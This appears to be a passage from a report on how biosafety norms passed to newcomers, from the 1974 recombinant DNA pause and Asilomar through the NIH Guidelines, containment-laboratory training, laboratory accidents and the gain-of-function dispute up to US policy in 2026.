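Physicists kept up their duty to warn the public through voluntary organisations, but in molecular biology safety became a condition of funding. In the 1970s, eleven molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and within two years the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had attached safety rules to its grants. From then on, newcomers worked under the rules whether or not they shared the concern behind them.

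### A student's experiment

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, took a three-week course on animal viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Its teacher, Robert Pollack, led a discussion of safety. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz mentioned a plan to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Alarmed, Pollack telephoned Berg and asked him to stop. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Pollack later compared the situation to the days before the atomic bomb.

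Berg saw no reason for alarm at first. Many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without falling ill, and, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, early batches of polio vaccine had contained it by accident without apparent harm. But he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, and he suspended the work that winter. Mertz had already dropped her plan. In 1972 she and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. She used it to make molecules containing SV40 genes, then sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria.

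Mertz had also taken a class at MIT in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed how people might misuse gene manipulation. In both courses, a working researcher brought up the dangers while teaching ordinary science, which is close to what critics of today's compulsory ethics modules recommend.

Berg noticed that many of the people now working with viruses were biochemists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they tended to treat viruses as chemical reagents and weren't used to microbiologists' precautions. When Berg had his own staff's blood tested, everyone had antibodies to SV40, a sign of exposure, though nobody was ill.

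The suspension put Berg's group at a disadvantage. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the corridor, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the Mertz–Davis technique to copy bacterial genes in *E. coli*. They then copied frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Morrow had chosen frog DNA partly because it seemed much less hazardous than a tumour virus. Berg learned of the frog experiment only after they had finished, and was upset at losing the credit for being first. Yi concludes that the suspension inadvertently gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. The players who contributed to a common pot in Ranehill's experiment faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

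### The pause of 1974

Boyer described the first experiments at a conference in June 1973. Younger scientists there raised questions about the technique's wider effects, and the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The Academy asked Berg for help, and he formed a small committee.

In what became known as the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

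1. Giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already carry, or new combinations of resistance genes that don't occur in nature.
2. Linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

They also advised caution with other animal DNA and asked NIH to form an advisory committee and write guidelines. An international meeting was to follow early the next year. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging potential risks from few data, and that researchers would have to postpone or perhaps abandon worthwhile experiments.

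The National Library of Medicine calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. Time magazine compared it with the physicists' appeal of 1939, but the biologists were asking for more, because the physicists withheld papers while continuing their experiments. Nobody inspected laboratories, so universal compliance is hard to prove, though no violation seems to have come to light.

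Several things made the pause easier to keep than Szilard's pact. Only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments, and researchers knew from the planned meeting when to expect a decision. Cohen, Boyer, Davis and Berg, who were best placed to gain by breaking the pause, had publicly promised to keep it by signing the letter. Joliot, by contrast, had learned of the physicists' proposal from a telegram.

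### What Asilomar agreed

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Time magazine reported that 134 scientists attended, while the National Library of Medicine puts the number at 150, plus several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most participants agreed that the research should resume under strict safeguards.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out two principles. Researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement defined four levels:

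| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No mouth-pipetting; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside; weakened host bacteria |
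| High | Some work that could make an organism more harmful | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated exhaust air and waste |

The most original precaution was biological. Participants realised that they could breed bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory, and they agreed to share these strains freely. A weakened strain gives some protection even when a new student spills it, so it depends less on every cohort learning good habits. (It does depend on somebody testing that the strain really is weak, which the statement required.)

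Some experiments remained off limits for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made potentially harmful products.

Berg and colleagues also expected the field to grow. They wanted annual meetings to reassess the risks and courses for laboratories new to the methods. The head of each laboratory had to explain the hazards to staff before an experiment began.

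The organisers kept biological weapons, the genetic modification of people and commercial interests off the agenda. Many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with biological weapons. The treaty came into force a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Genetic modification of people was left out although Berg had discussed gene therapy at a smaller meeting in 1973. Berg also knew that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques three months before the organisers' meeting.

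The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days. But later rules grew out of that agreement, so biologists learned a lot from them about accidents and very little about misuse.

### How the NIH Guidelines worked

NIH issued its Guidelines in July 1976. Researchers used them to look up the levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, required for a planned experiment. P1 meant ordinary good practice, P3 meant keeping the whole laboratory at negative air pressure, and P4 meant the precautions used for the deadliest known pathogens. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

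Putting random pieces of rat DNA into *E. coli*, for example, required P3 and EK2 containment. A local committee checked that the laboratory had suitable facilities, and NIH's reviewers checked the classification when they considered the grant. The national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised on how to classify unfamiliar experiments, which weakened strains to approve and when to change the rules, but NIH's director made the final decisions.

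The Guidelines bound researchers through their NIH funding, so they didn't bind a company that used its own money. This mattered less in 1976 than it does now, because NIH then paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Today the Guidelines apply to any institution that receives NIH support for such research, and an institution that breaks them can face extra conditions on its grants or lose its funding.

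In 1977 a UCSF team racing to copy the rat insulin gene broke the rules by using carrier DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. The researchers destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Yi takes the episode as evidence that the rules didn't effectively control the commercial race. That seems a little harsh, since the team redid the experiment, but the breach happened only about a year after the rules appeared, at a university where people knew them well.

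Martin Cline of UCLA received a heavier penalty. In 1980 he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and he gave up a senior post and lost NIH funding as a result. These cases involved established researchers with much to gain, much like the persistent offenders in Basbug's inspection records.

For most newcomers, the local Institutional Biosafety Committee matters more than the threat of lost grants. Each committee has at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. It assesses the containment level, the facilities, the procedures and the training of the people involved. A student joining a laboratory therefore finds approved protocols, compulsory training and usually a sign on the door showing the biosafety level.

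A profession has developed around these duties. ABSA International (2026) represents biosafety officers, committee members and other specialists in universities, companies and government laboratories. Graduate students leave after several years, but a biosafety officer may stay for decades and train each new cohort. The norm therefore depends much less on any one research group remembering it.

The system was less good at preserving restraint. In 1971 Mertz and Berg had to ask whether they should do an experiment at all, while a researcher following the Guidelines mainly had to ask what level of containment it required. Much of the original norm of restraint had become a norm about working practices, which is easier to teach and check.

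### Loosening and tightening the rules

NIH lowered many containment levels in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to experience showing that the dangers were minimal. Researchers had also tested for harm. In one set of experiments, NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own.

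The historian Susan Wright disputes that evidence drove the change. She argues that biologists narrowed the question to whether the standard strain could start an epidemic, and that competition and commercial hopes encouraged them to settle it quickly. The people judging the risk did have an interest in the answer. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, had been campaigning against legal controls since 1975, well before the polyoma results. Yi writes that by the late 1970s, complaints about regulation and patents increasingly overshadowed concerns about safety.

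Even so, the rules seem to have been relaxed mostly because researchers had learned more. The Asilomar statement had called for stricter standards at first and changes as knowledge improved, so the agreement allowed for lowering the levels in response to evidence. An absence of accidents in 1978 proved little, because strict containment might have prevented them. But companies have since grown engineered bacteria in huge quantities to make insulin and other drugs, and no known epidemic has resulted. This record supports relaxing the rules for ordinary laboratory strains, but it has little bearing on engineered pathogens.

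The national committee's role later shrank. From 1990 it reviewed individual proposals to treat patients with engineered genes, until NIH ended these reviews in 2019. NIH reasoned that the Food and Drug Administration already oversaw the trials, and that no other area of clinical research had to report to both agencies. It renamed the committee and asked it to advise on emerging technologies. The change removed duplication but also closed a national forum where researchers had sometimes had to defend a new kind of experiment in public.

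NIH has also tightened the rules when it was concerned about a new technique. In 2024 it added requirements for gene drives, which spread an inserted gene through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would (NIH, 2024). This suggests that the norm has not simply worn away.

A larger reform began in September 2025. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, contains a draft policy to replace the Guidelines altogether. It would cover research on natural human pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms, and would apply to all biomedical research with such hazards at any institution receiving NIH money, whoever pays for the work. The comparison table from NIH (2026) shows changes in both directions:

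| | Current rules | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk projects | Full committee must review those that need approval | One member or a small group can approve some types |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | Local committee decides for less dangerous agents, and for others once NIH has approved |
| Incident reports | Public can request them | Institution must post them online |
| Engineered plants | Covered | Not covered |

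Public minutes are already compulsory for committee meetings held since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The draft would also let institutions report near-misses confidentially to a new data centre, and NIH couldn't use those reports for enforcement unless the incident had caused an infection or a release. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The timetable in NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) called for a final policy that autumn, and the new rules would take effect six months after publication. Institutions with no NIH funding would still be free to ignore them. (A separate federal policy covers experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.)

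### What later biologists knew about misuse

From the mid-2000s, Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando held seminars for life scientists, first in Britain and then in more than a dozen countries. They presented cases in which published research might help someone make a weapon and asked what the scientists would have done. The participants worked under containment rules every day, but most knew little about the debate over misuse or about the Biological Weapons Convention, and few thought their own work contributed to the danger. People who came to departmental seminars weren't a random sample, but the pattern recurred in many places.

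In a 2009 survey by the National Academies and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, some life scientists reported going further than the rules required. The survey went to about 10,000 of the association's members in the life sciences, and roughly 2,000 replied. About 15% of these said they had changed what they did because they worried about misuse, for example by avoiding a project or collaboration, or by leaving something out of a publication. This is rare evidence of restraint that may have involved real sacrifice. However, people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the share among all life scientists could be much lower.

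The two results are compatible. No form or committee routinely brought misuse to biologists' attention, so their awareness of it depended on whom they had met and what they had read.

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) tries to reach biologists earlier. Each year several thousand students, mostly undergraduates, form teams to engineer organisms. Teams must describe their safety precautions and get permission to use organisms or parts that aren't on an approved list. They may not release engineered organisms outside the laboratory, and the organisers can disqualify teams that break the safety rules. Judges also consider how a team has thought about its project's effects on society.

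iGEM has unusually high turnover because most participants are new every year. Its norms persist because the organisers stay and every team has to deal with them to compete. Students also have a reason to think about misuse while they can still change the project, unlike authors who fill in a conference checklist after the research is finished. But the students want a medal, and their behaviour in the competition doesn't show what they will do ten years later when they are competing for grants.

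Geneticists followed the Asilomar pattern when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it feasible to alter human embryos. *Trust in Science* describes the same sequence as in the 1970s, from informal discussion to a published call for a ban and then a conference. These appeals did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had trained in the United States and knew of the debate. Many colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

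### Critics and defenders of the Asilomar model

Later researchers have inherited a story about Asilomar as well as a set of rules. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) summarises three versions of that story distinguished by the historian Luis Campos. In one, scientists behaved responsibly and governed themselves well. In another, they created needless alarm and disrupted good research. In the third, an elite acted to avoid outside regulation.

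*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is the approach to scientific self-regulation it established, more than its specific rules. Critics worry that the people who want to do the research also decide which risks count, so wider questions never reach the agenda and the public has reason to distrust the result. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) applies lessons from biotechnology to the AI principles that the Future of Life Institute named after Asilomar.

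Defenders reply that the process worked. Berg thought that early caution had done much to calm public fears and that common rules let the research move faster afterwards. Few other appeals by scientists for restraint have become enforceable rules within two years.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, give some support to each side. In 1976 Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory led to televised city council hearings, so the NIH rules hadn't reassured everyone. The city halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents, most of them without scientific training. After months of study, the panel recommended allowing the research under NIH's rules with some extra safeguards, and the city wrote this recommendation into law in 1977. The National Library of Medicine's statement that no federal, state or local controls became law is therefore wrong. According to the University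 of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because the city's rules were consistent and enforceable.

The residents reached a conclusion close to the scientists', which suggests that Asilomar's technical judgment was reasonable. The outcome also weakens the case for leaving the public out, because ordinary people understood the issue and didn't destroy the field. Scheffler (2025) finds that a wide range of communities helped determine Asilomar's effects as the biotechnology industry grew, and that they asked broader questions than the scientists had in 1975.

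### The 2025 meeting

Campos and several colleagues tried to answer these criticisms in February 2025 by bringing more than 300 people to Asilomar for a meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar. Artists, social scientists, policymakers and company founders attended as well as biologists, and this time the agenda included biological weapons. The organisers also invited 60 "next-generation leaders", who helped to run sessions. One of them, Wasim Sajjad, wrote a short guide to bioweapons and helped a working group define red lines for research, according to the Global Young Academy. Another, Abugu, left convinced that scientists should involve the public earlier and explain themselves in simpler language (Abugu, 2025).

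Young researchers also raised concerns in the 1970s, but Mertz and students like her had little part in the 1975 decisions. Beginners who help write a norm should be more likely to defend it, though the 60 were a selected group who already cared about the subject.

The meeting produced 27 "entreaties" instead of one statement. Each needed endorsement from at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, so publication alone doesn't show that a norm had wide support. One entreaty condemns biological weapons, and others deal with AI and the release of engineered organisms. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the 1975 statement became binding only because NIH adopted it. No funder has committed in advance to adopting the entreaties.

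Participants discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences, as an example of how easily restraint can fail without such backing. Its developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of the model's publication a user had added the missing data and put the altered model online. In 1974 a few laboratories could keep a pause by agreeing among themselves, but anyone with the right skills could reverse the Evo 2 developers' decision to leave out those viruses.

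GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) publicised a statement by 49 organisations and 41 individuals that challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy. In a later report, GMWatch complained that participants saw danger mainly in "bad actors" outside their own circles. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified crops, so it had reason to criticise the meeting, but its complaint resembles Rappert and Dando's finding that few scientists thought their own research added to the threat.

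### Mirror life

The clearest recent proposal for restraint, made two months before the meeting, concerned "mirror" bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in a left- or right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and its natural predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

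*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024) warned of this danger. Its 38 authors included synthetic biologists, immunologists and ecologists. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders should not support work towards that goal. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped.

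The proposal resembles the Berg letter in that people close to the research asked for a limit before any accident. But Berg's committee was delaying experiments that rivals could do within weeks, while the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought one was probably at least a decade away. Few careers depend on making one, so most biologists lose nothing by agreeing. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would hold back if they had something to lose, but it is also easier to settle the matter now, before researchers have built careers on the work.

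The limit still isn't backed by an equivalent of the NIH Guidelines. Slides presented to the National Academies in 2025 concluded that current governance couldn't prevent, detect or respond to synthetic mirror life, and suggested monitoring purchases of mirror-image DNA. Suppliers could monitor every customer's purchases, including those of a student who had never heard of the warning.

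## Virology: supervised training in containment laboratories and the dispute over which experiments to do

In virology, unlike mirror-life research, some careers depend on experiments that other scientists want to stop. The two sides have argued in public since 2011 without settling on a norm of restraint. Over the same period, virologists have largely agreed on how newcomers should learn to handle deadly viruses, and experienced staff train them in person.

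### Learning to work in high containment

Laboratories handle microbes at one of four biosafety levels, which resemble levels P1 to P4 in the early NIH Guidelines. At level 1, people work at an open bench with microbes that rarely harm healthy adults. Level 2 covers germs such as *Salmonella*, which cause illness but don't usually spread through the air. Level 3 is for germs such as the tuberculosis bacterium, which can cause serious disease when someone breathes them in, so air flows into the room and leaves through filters. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which are often fatal and mostly have no reliable cure, so staff wear pressurised suits or reach into sealed cabinets through gloves.

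High containment usually means biosafety levels 3 and 4. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites counts of 1,362 level 3 laboratories in the United States in 2008 and 38 level 4 laboratories worldwide in 2010–11.

For decades a small group of scientists ran the level 4 laboratories. Le Duc, Anderson and colleagues (2008) recall in *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* that directors generally took part in the research, trained their colleagues personally and kept out people who weren't suited to the work. Then fear of bioterrorism and new diseases led the US government to build more laboratories, and experienced people became scarce. The directors of most existing and planned North American level 4 laboratories met and agreed on three stages of training: classroom theory, practice in the facility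 with an instructor, and work with live pathogens beside a mentor.

The last stage of training has no set number of hours. The mentor and the laboratory director decide when someone may work alone, a decision Le Duc and colleagues call "subjective". Some people never get permission and must always work with a more experienced partner.

China's first level 4 laboratory, in Wuhan, put more of the process into numbers. According to Xia, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China*, applicants must already be proficient at lower levels, particularly level 3, and pass medical and security checks. The course then has these steps:

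1. Lectures on up to 14 topics, depending on the trainee's job, at about 45 minutes each. Trainees must score above 90% in an exam before they continue.
2. Practice on up to six topics, including suits, spills and alarms, in a replica laboratory that contains no microbes.
3. Work in the real laboratory under a mentor, for a set number of hours and entries.
4. A final exam, after which the director reviews the records and the mentor's recommendation.

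A newly certified person may get a green grade, which allows entry only with a mentor or other expert. People with an orange grade can enter on their own, and people with a red grade can also teach.

All 14 lectures would take ten and a half hours, not much more than the eight hours NIH expects of a course in research conduct. But level 4 trainees then have to do the work correctly while somebody watches, so the programme tests behaviour as well as knowledge.

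Other programmes vary in length and in how they keep skills fresh. Some American institutions add a three-week course, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. People with access to "select agents", the germs and toxins that the US government controls most tightly, must retrain at least once a year (*Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*). *Biosafety and biosecurity capacity building* describes a Kenyan level 3 programme in which mentors use a checklist of core practices and staff retrain before each new study. *Infravec2 guidelines for the design and operation of containment level 2*, written for European laboratories that keep infected insects, suggests a refresher for anyone who has been away for about six months.

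Judging by the experiments on turnover, this setting is close to ideal for passing on a norm, because newcomers arrive a few at a time and a careless trainee endangers the mentor too. Trainees can also take the norm to other laboratories. Before the Wuhan laboratory opened, seven of its staff trained in Lyon, Galveston or Geelong, and they became its main instructors.

### How often people still get infected

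Nobody has a complete count of laboratory infections, so it is hard to judge how well the training works. The microbiologist Robert Pike collected 3,921 cases from the decades up to the mid-1970s. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. The risk to each worker has probably fallen, since the later count is lower and far more people now do this work. But the two counts used different methods, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* warns that no such list is complete, partly because the original reports depend on people choosing to report incidents.

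The American figures for select agents are more useful, because laboratories have to report releases. From 2004 to 2010 they reported 639, of which 11 involved an infection. None of these infections was fatal or spread to anyone else. About 10,600 people had approved access in 2010. If the number was similar in the other years, there was roughly one infection for every 6,800 person-years. The rate must have been higher among people who worked with live germs every day, but this is still a good safety record for the workers. It is less reassuring for the public, because one infection with a virus that spreads easily could do more harm than all 11 of these.

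The study of 309 incidents attributed 69% of them to errors of procedure. The people who make these errors are often already well trained, so more training may not prevent them. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, mostly in highly educated people with years of experience. But experienced staff may do more of the risky work, and six of the nine cases involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, which don't normally require high containment.

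Canada also counts exposures that don't lead to illness. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 exposures that year, or 3.8 per 100 licences, and two suspected infections. Even when an infection is confirmed, its cause often remains uncertain, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*. The draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would require institutions to report any incident at level 3 or 4, including potential exposures, which should eventually give researchers better data.

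### What went wrong in six accidents

Investigations of individual accidents give a better idea of whether people didn't know a safety norm, knew it and ignored it, or worked in an institution that undermined it.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox. She died the next month. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory run by Henry Bedson, a respected virologist. A government inquiry found that some of Bedson's staff had no special training and that people handled the virus outside safety cabinets. The laboratory was due to close at the end of the year, and Bedson had increased the work to finish in time while telling the World Health Organization that it had declined. Official inspectors had twice let the laboratory continue although it fell well short of the required standard. Bedson knew the norm and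 put a deadline first, and the people who should have stopped him didn't. (How the virus reached Parker is still uncertain, and a court acquitted the university.)

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, but researchers in three places caught the virus from laboratories within the next year. The first was a graduate student in Singapore who thought he was working only with West Nile virus. His material was contaminated with SARS virus, which the laboratory also handled. Investigators criticised the laboratory's practices and his training, so this is the clearest case of a newcomer who hadn't learned safety norms.

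In December 2003 a senior researcher in Taiwan caught SARS in a level 4 laboratory. In a hurry before a trip to a conference, he had cleaned up a waste leak without taking all the precautions he knew were required. He then stayed at home with a fever for several days before going to hospital.

The worst of the SARS accidents came to light in Beijing in April 2004. Researchers at the national virology institute had worked outside containment with virus they believed they had killed. The institute had allowed this, though nobody had properly tested whether the killing method worked. Nine people fell ill, and one researcher's mother died. Investigators later found that two other workers had caught SARS at the institute in February without anyone noticing. The head of China's disease control centre resigned.

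The American incidents of 2014 happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which other laboratories look to for safety advice. In June, scientists there tried to kill anthrax bacteria with an unapproved method, then sent the bacteria to colleagues in lower-containment laboratories. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though none fell ill. The group had no written plan that a supervisor had reviewed.

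In July, CDC's leaders learned of another mistake. An influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Staff had known for more than six weeks. A scientist hurrying to get to a meeting had spent 51 minutes on a procedure that should have taken at least 90. The scientist knew the norm, but outside experts who later reviewed the agency put much of the blame on its leaders, whose commitment to safety they found inconsistent and insufficient.

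Also in July, staff found vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on NIH's campus near Washington. They dated from the 1950s, and everyone who knew about them had presumably left.

In four of the six accidents, somebody handled a dangerous germ believing it was dead or something milder. A trainee can learn perfect technique for level 4 and still send a live sample to people who don't know they need protective suits. Their safety depends on whoever tests the sample and on a manager who insists on the test.

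Haste contributed to three of the accidents, in Birmingham, Taiwan and the CDC influenza laboratory. The people responsible were all experienced, and they cut corners to save anywhere from 40 minutes to a few months. Hands-on training seems to pass on knowledge and ordinary compliance very well, but compliance under pressure depends more on the institution. Nobody records the occasions when people in the same position followed the full procedure, so we can't know how often they did.

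### The bird flu experiments and the researchers' pause

Containment training also does not settle whether anyone should do an experiment at all. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines gain-of-function research as altering infectious agents or toxins to make them better at causing disease, spreading or infecting new hosts. The research is meant to help scientists predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines and other countermeasures. Many biologists use the term more broadly for any change that gives an organism a new ability, including changes that nobody worries about, which has caused a lot of confusion.

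In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 viruses that could pass between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. A US government advisory board recommended that journals leave out the methods, but changed its mind after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Unlike the physicists' wartime committee, the board could only advise on publication, and it did so after the experiments were over and many people had seen the results.

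In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this work to allow time for discussion, but it lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued new policies for such research in February 2013, a month after the pause ended.

As in 1974, the main competitors stopped together, so nobody lost a discovery to a rival by taking part. But this pause didn't end in rules that most of the field accepted. The influenza researchers decided for themselves that there had been enough discussion, and their critics disagreed.

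### The arguments for and against

The accidents of 2014 restarted the dispute. That July a group of scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a halt to creating new potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. The statement by this Cambridge Working Group suggested a process modelled on Asilomar, and more than 300 people eventually endorsed it. Within weeks of the meeting, other researchers formed Scientists for Science, which argued that trained people could do the work safely under existing rules.

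The Cambridge group argues that even a tiny chance of an accident with a new pandemic virus matters a great deal, because it could kill millions of people who never agreed to the risk. An accident with most other pathogens hurts the person involved and perhaps a few contacts. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leading member, also argued that researchers could learn much of what they need more safely, for example by studying viruses that already circulate or parts of a virus that can't spread.

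Scientists for Science replied that the benefits of basic research are often unexpected and take years to appear, so a calculation made in advance will undervalue them. Influenza viruses also change in nature, and if researchers know which changes are dangerous, health agencies can watch for them in birds and prepare vaccines earlier.

Both sides tried to quantify the risk. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby multiplied the infection rate in American level 3 laboratories, about two per thousand laboratory-years, by estimates of the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. They put the risk of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work. Fouchier responded with a calculation for his own laboratory, where staff had extra equipment, vaccinations, and plans for quarantine and treatment. He concluded that a pandemic would happen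 less than once in 33 billion years.

These estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an influenza laboratory would be about as safe as average, while Fouchier gave full credit to every safeguard in a particularly good one and multiplied the small probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. At CDC and in Birmingham, one rushed person or one negligent manager weakened several safeguards at once. Fouchier was probably right that his laboratory was safer than average, but no laboratory has a long enough record to support a figure like his.

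Pride in safe working practices can therefore make the case for restraint less persuasive to virologists. A virologist who has spent years learning to work safely, and has seen colleagues do so, has good personal evidence that the danger is under control, and most of the accidents that worry critics happened in other laboratories.

Covid-19 made the argument much more hostile. Some people suspected that the virus came from research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals. The dispute continues. (The institute's researchers did their coronavirus work mostly at levels 2 and 3, so the level 4 course wouldn't have been the relevant safeguard.)

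In January 2023, 156 virologists published a commentary, "Virology under the Microscope", asking for a more rational discussion. They argued that gain-of-function methods had contributed to vaccines and treatments, that virologists already worked under several layers of oversight, and that vague new restrictions would leave the world less prepared for the next outbreak. They were right that much public criticism failed to distinguish routine virology from the few experiments in dispute. But the Cambridge group had asked to stop only those few, so a general defence of virology does little to answer that request.

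### Rules that kept changing

Researchers did not agree, so the US government decided, several times.

| Rule | In force | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | Stopped federal money for certain gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS (a related coronavirus) |
| Extra review | December 2017 to May 2025 | Added a federal review before funding work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous |
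| 2024 policy | Due to start in May 2025 | Combined that review with older rules on research open to misuse, and covered more experiments |
| Executive order | From May 2025 | Suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research |
| 2026 policy | Issued July 2026 | Bans federal funding for such research |

Officials ended the 2014 pause by adding another stage of review for grants, as The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports. Only a handful of projects reached the new review panel, so most virologists never dealt with it. The government also kept the panel members' names secret, so outsiders couldn't learn from the panel's decisions.

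The 2024 policy came closest to settling the dispute. It covered more research than before but less than a 2023 proposal (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave it an A minus, regretting only its lack of transparency. Scientists who had warned against obstructing useful research were also largely optimistic. One of them, the biosafety specialist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

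President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, and two days later NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the order superseded the 2024 policy. NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told researchers to look for it in their current projects. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described Lipsitch as cautiously supportive of the order, while other experts found its wording vague and too broad.

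NIH staff then disagreed about what the order covered. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces an NIH statement saying that staff at the agency's infectious disease institute had identified projects that might qualify and had then "inappropriately" removed those they judged not to be dangerous. The agency's deputy director ordered them to submit the full list. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were on hold and that about half concerned tuberculosis. This supports the critics' complaint about vagueness, because tuberculosis is an odd main target for a rule about engineered pandemics. It kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

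The United States Government (2026) published its replacement policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Creating mirror organisms also counts, so US funding rules now include the limit that scientists asked for in 2024.

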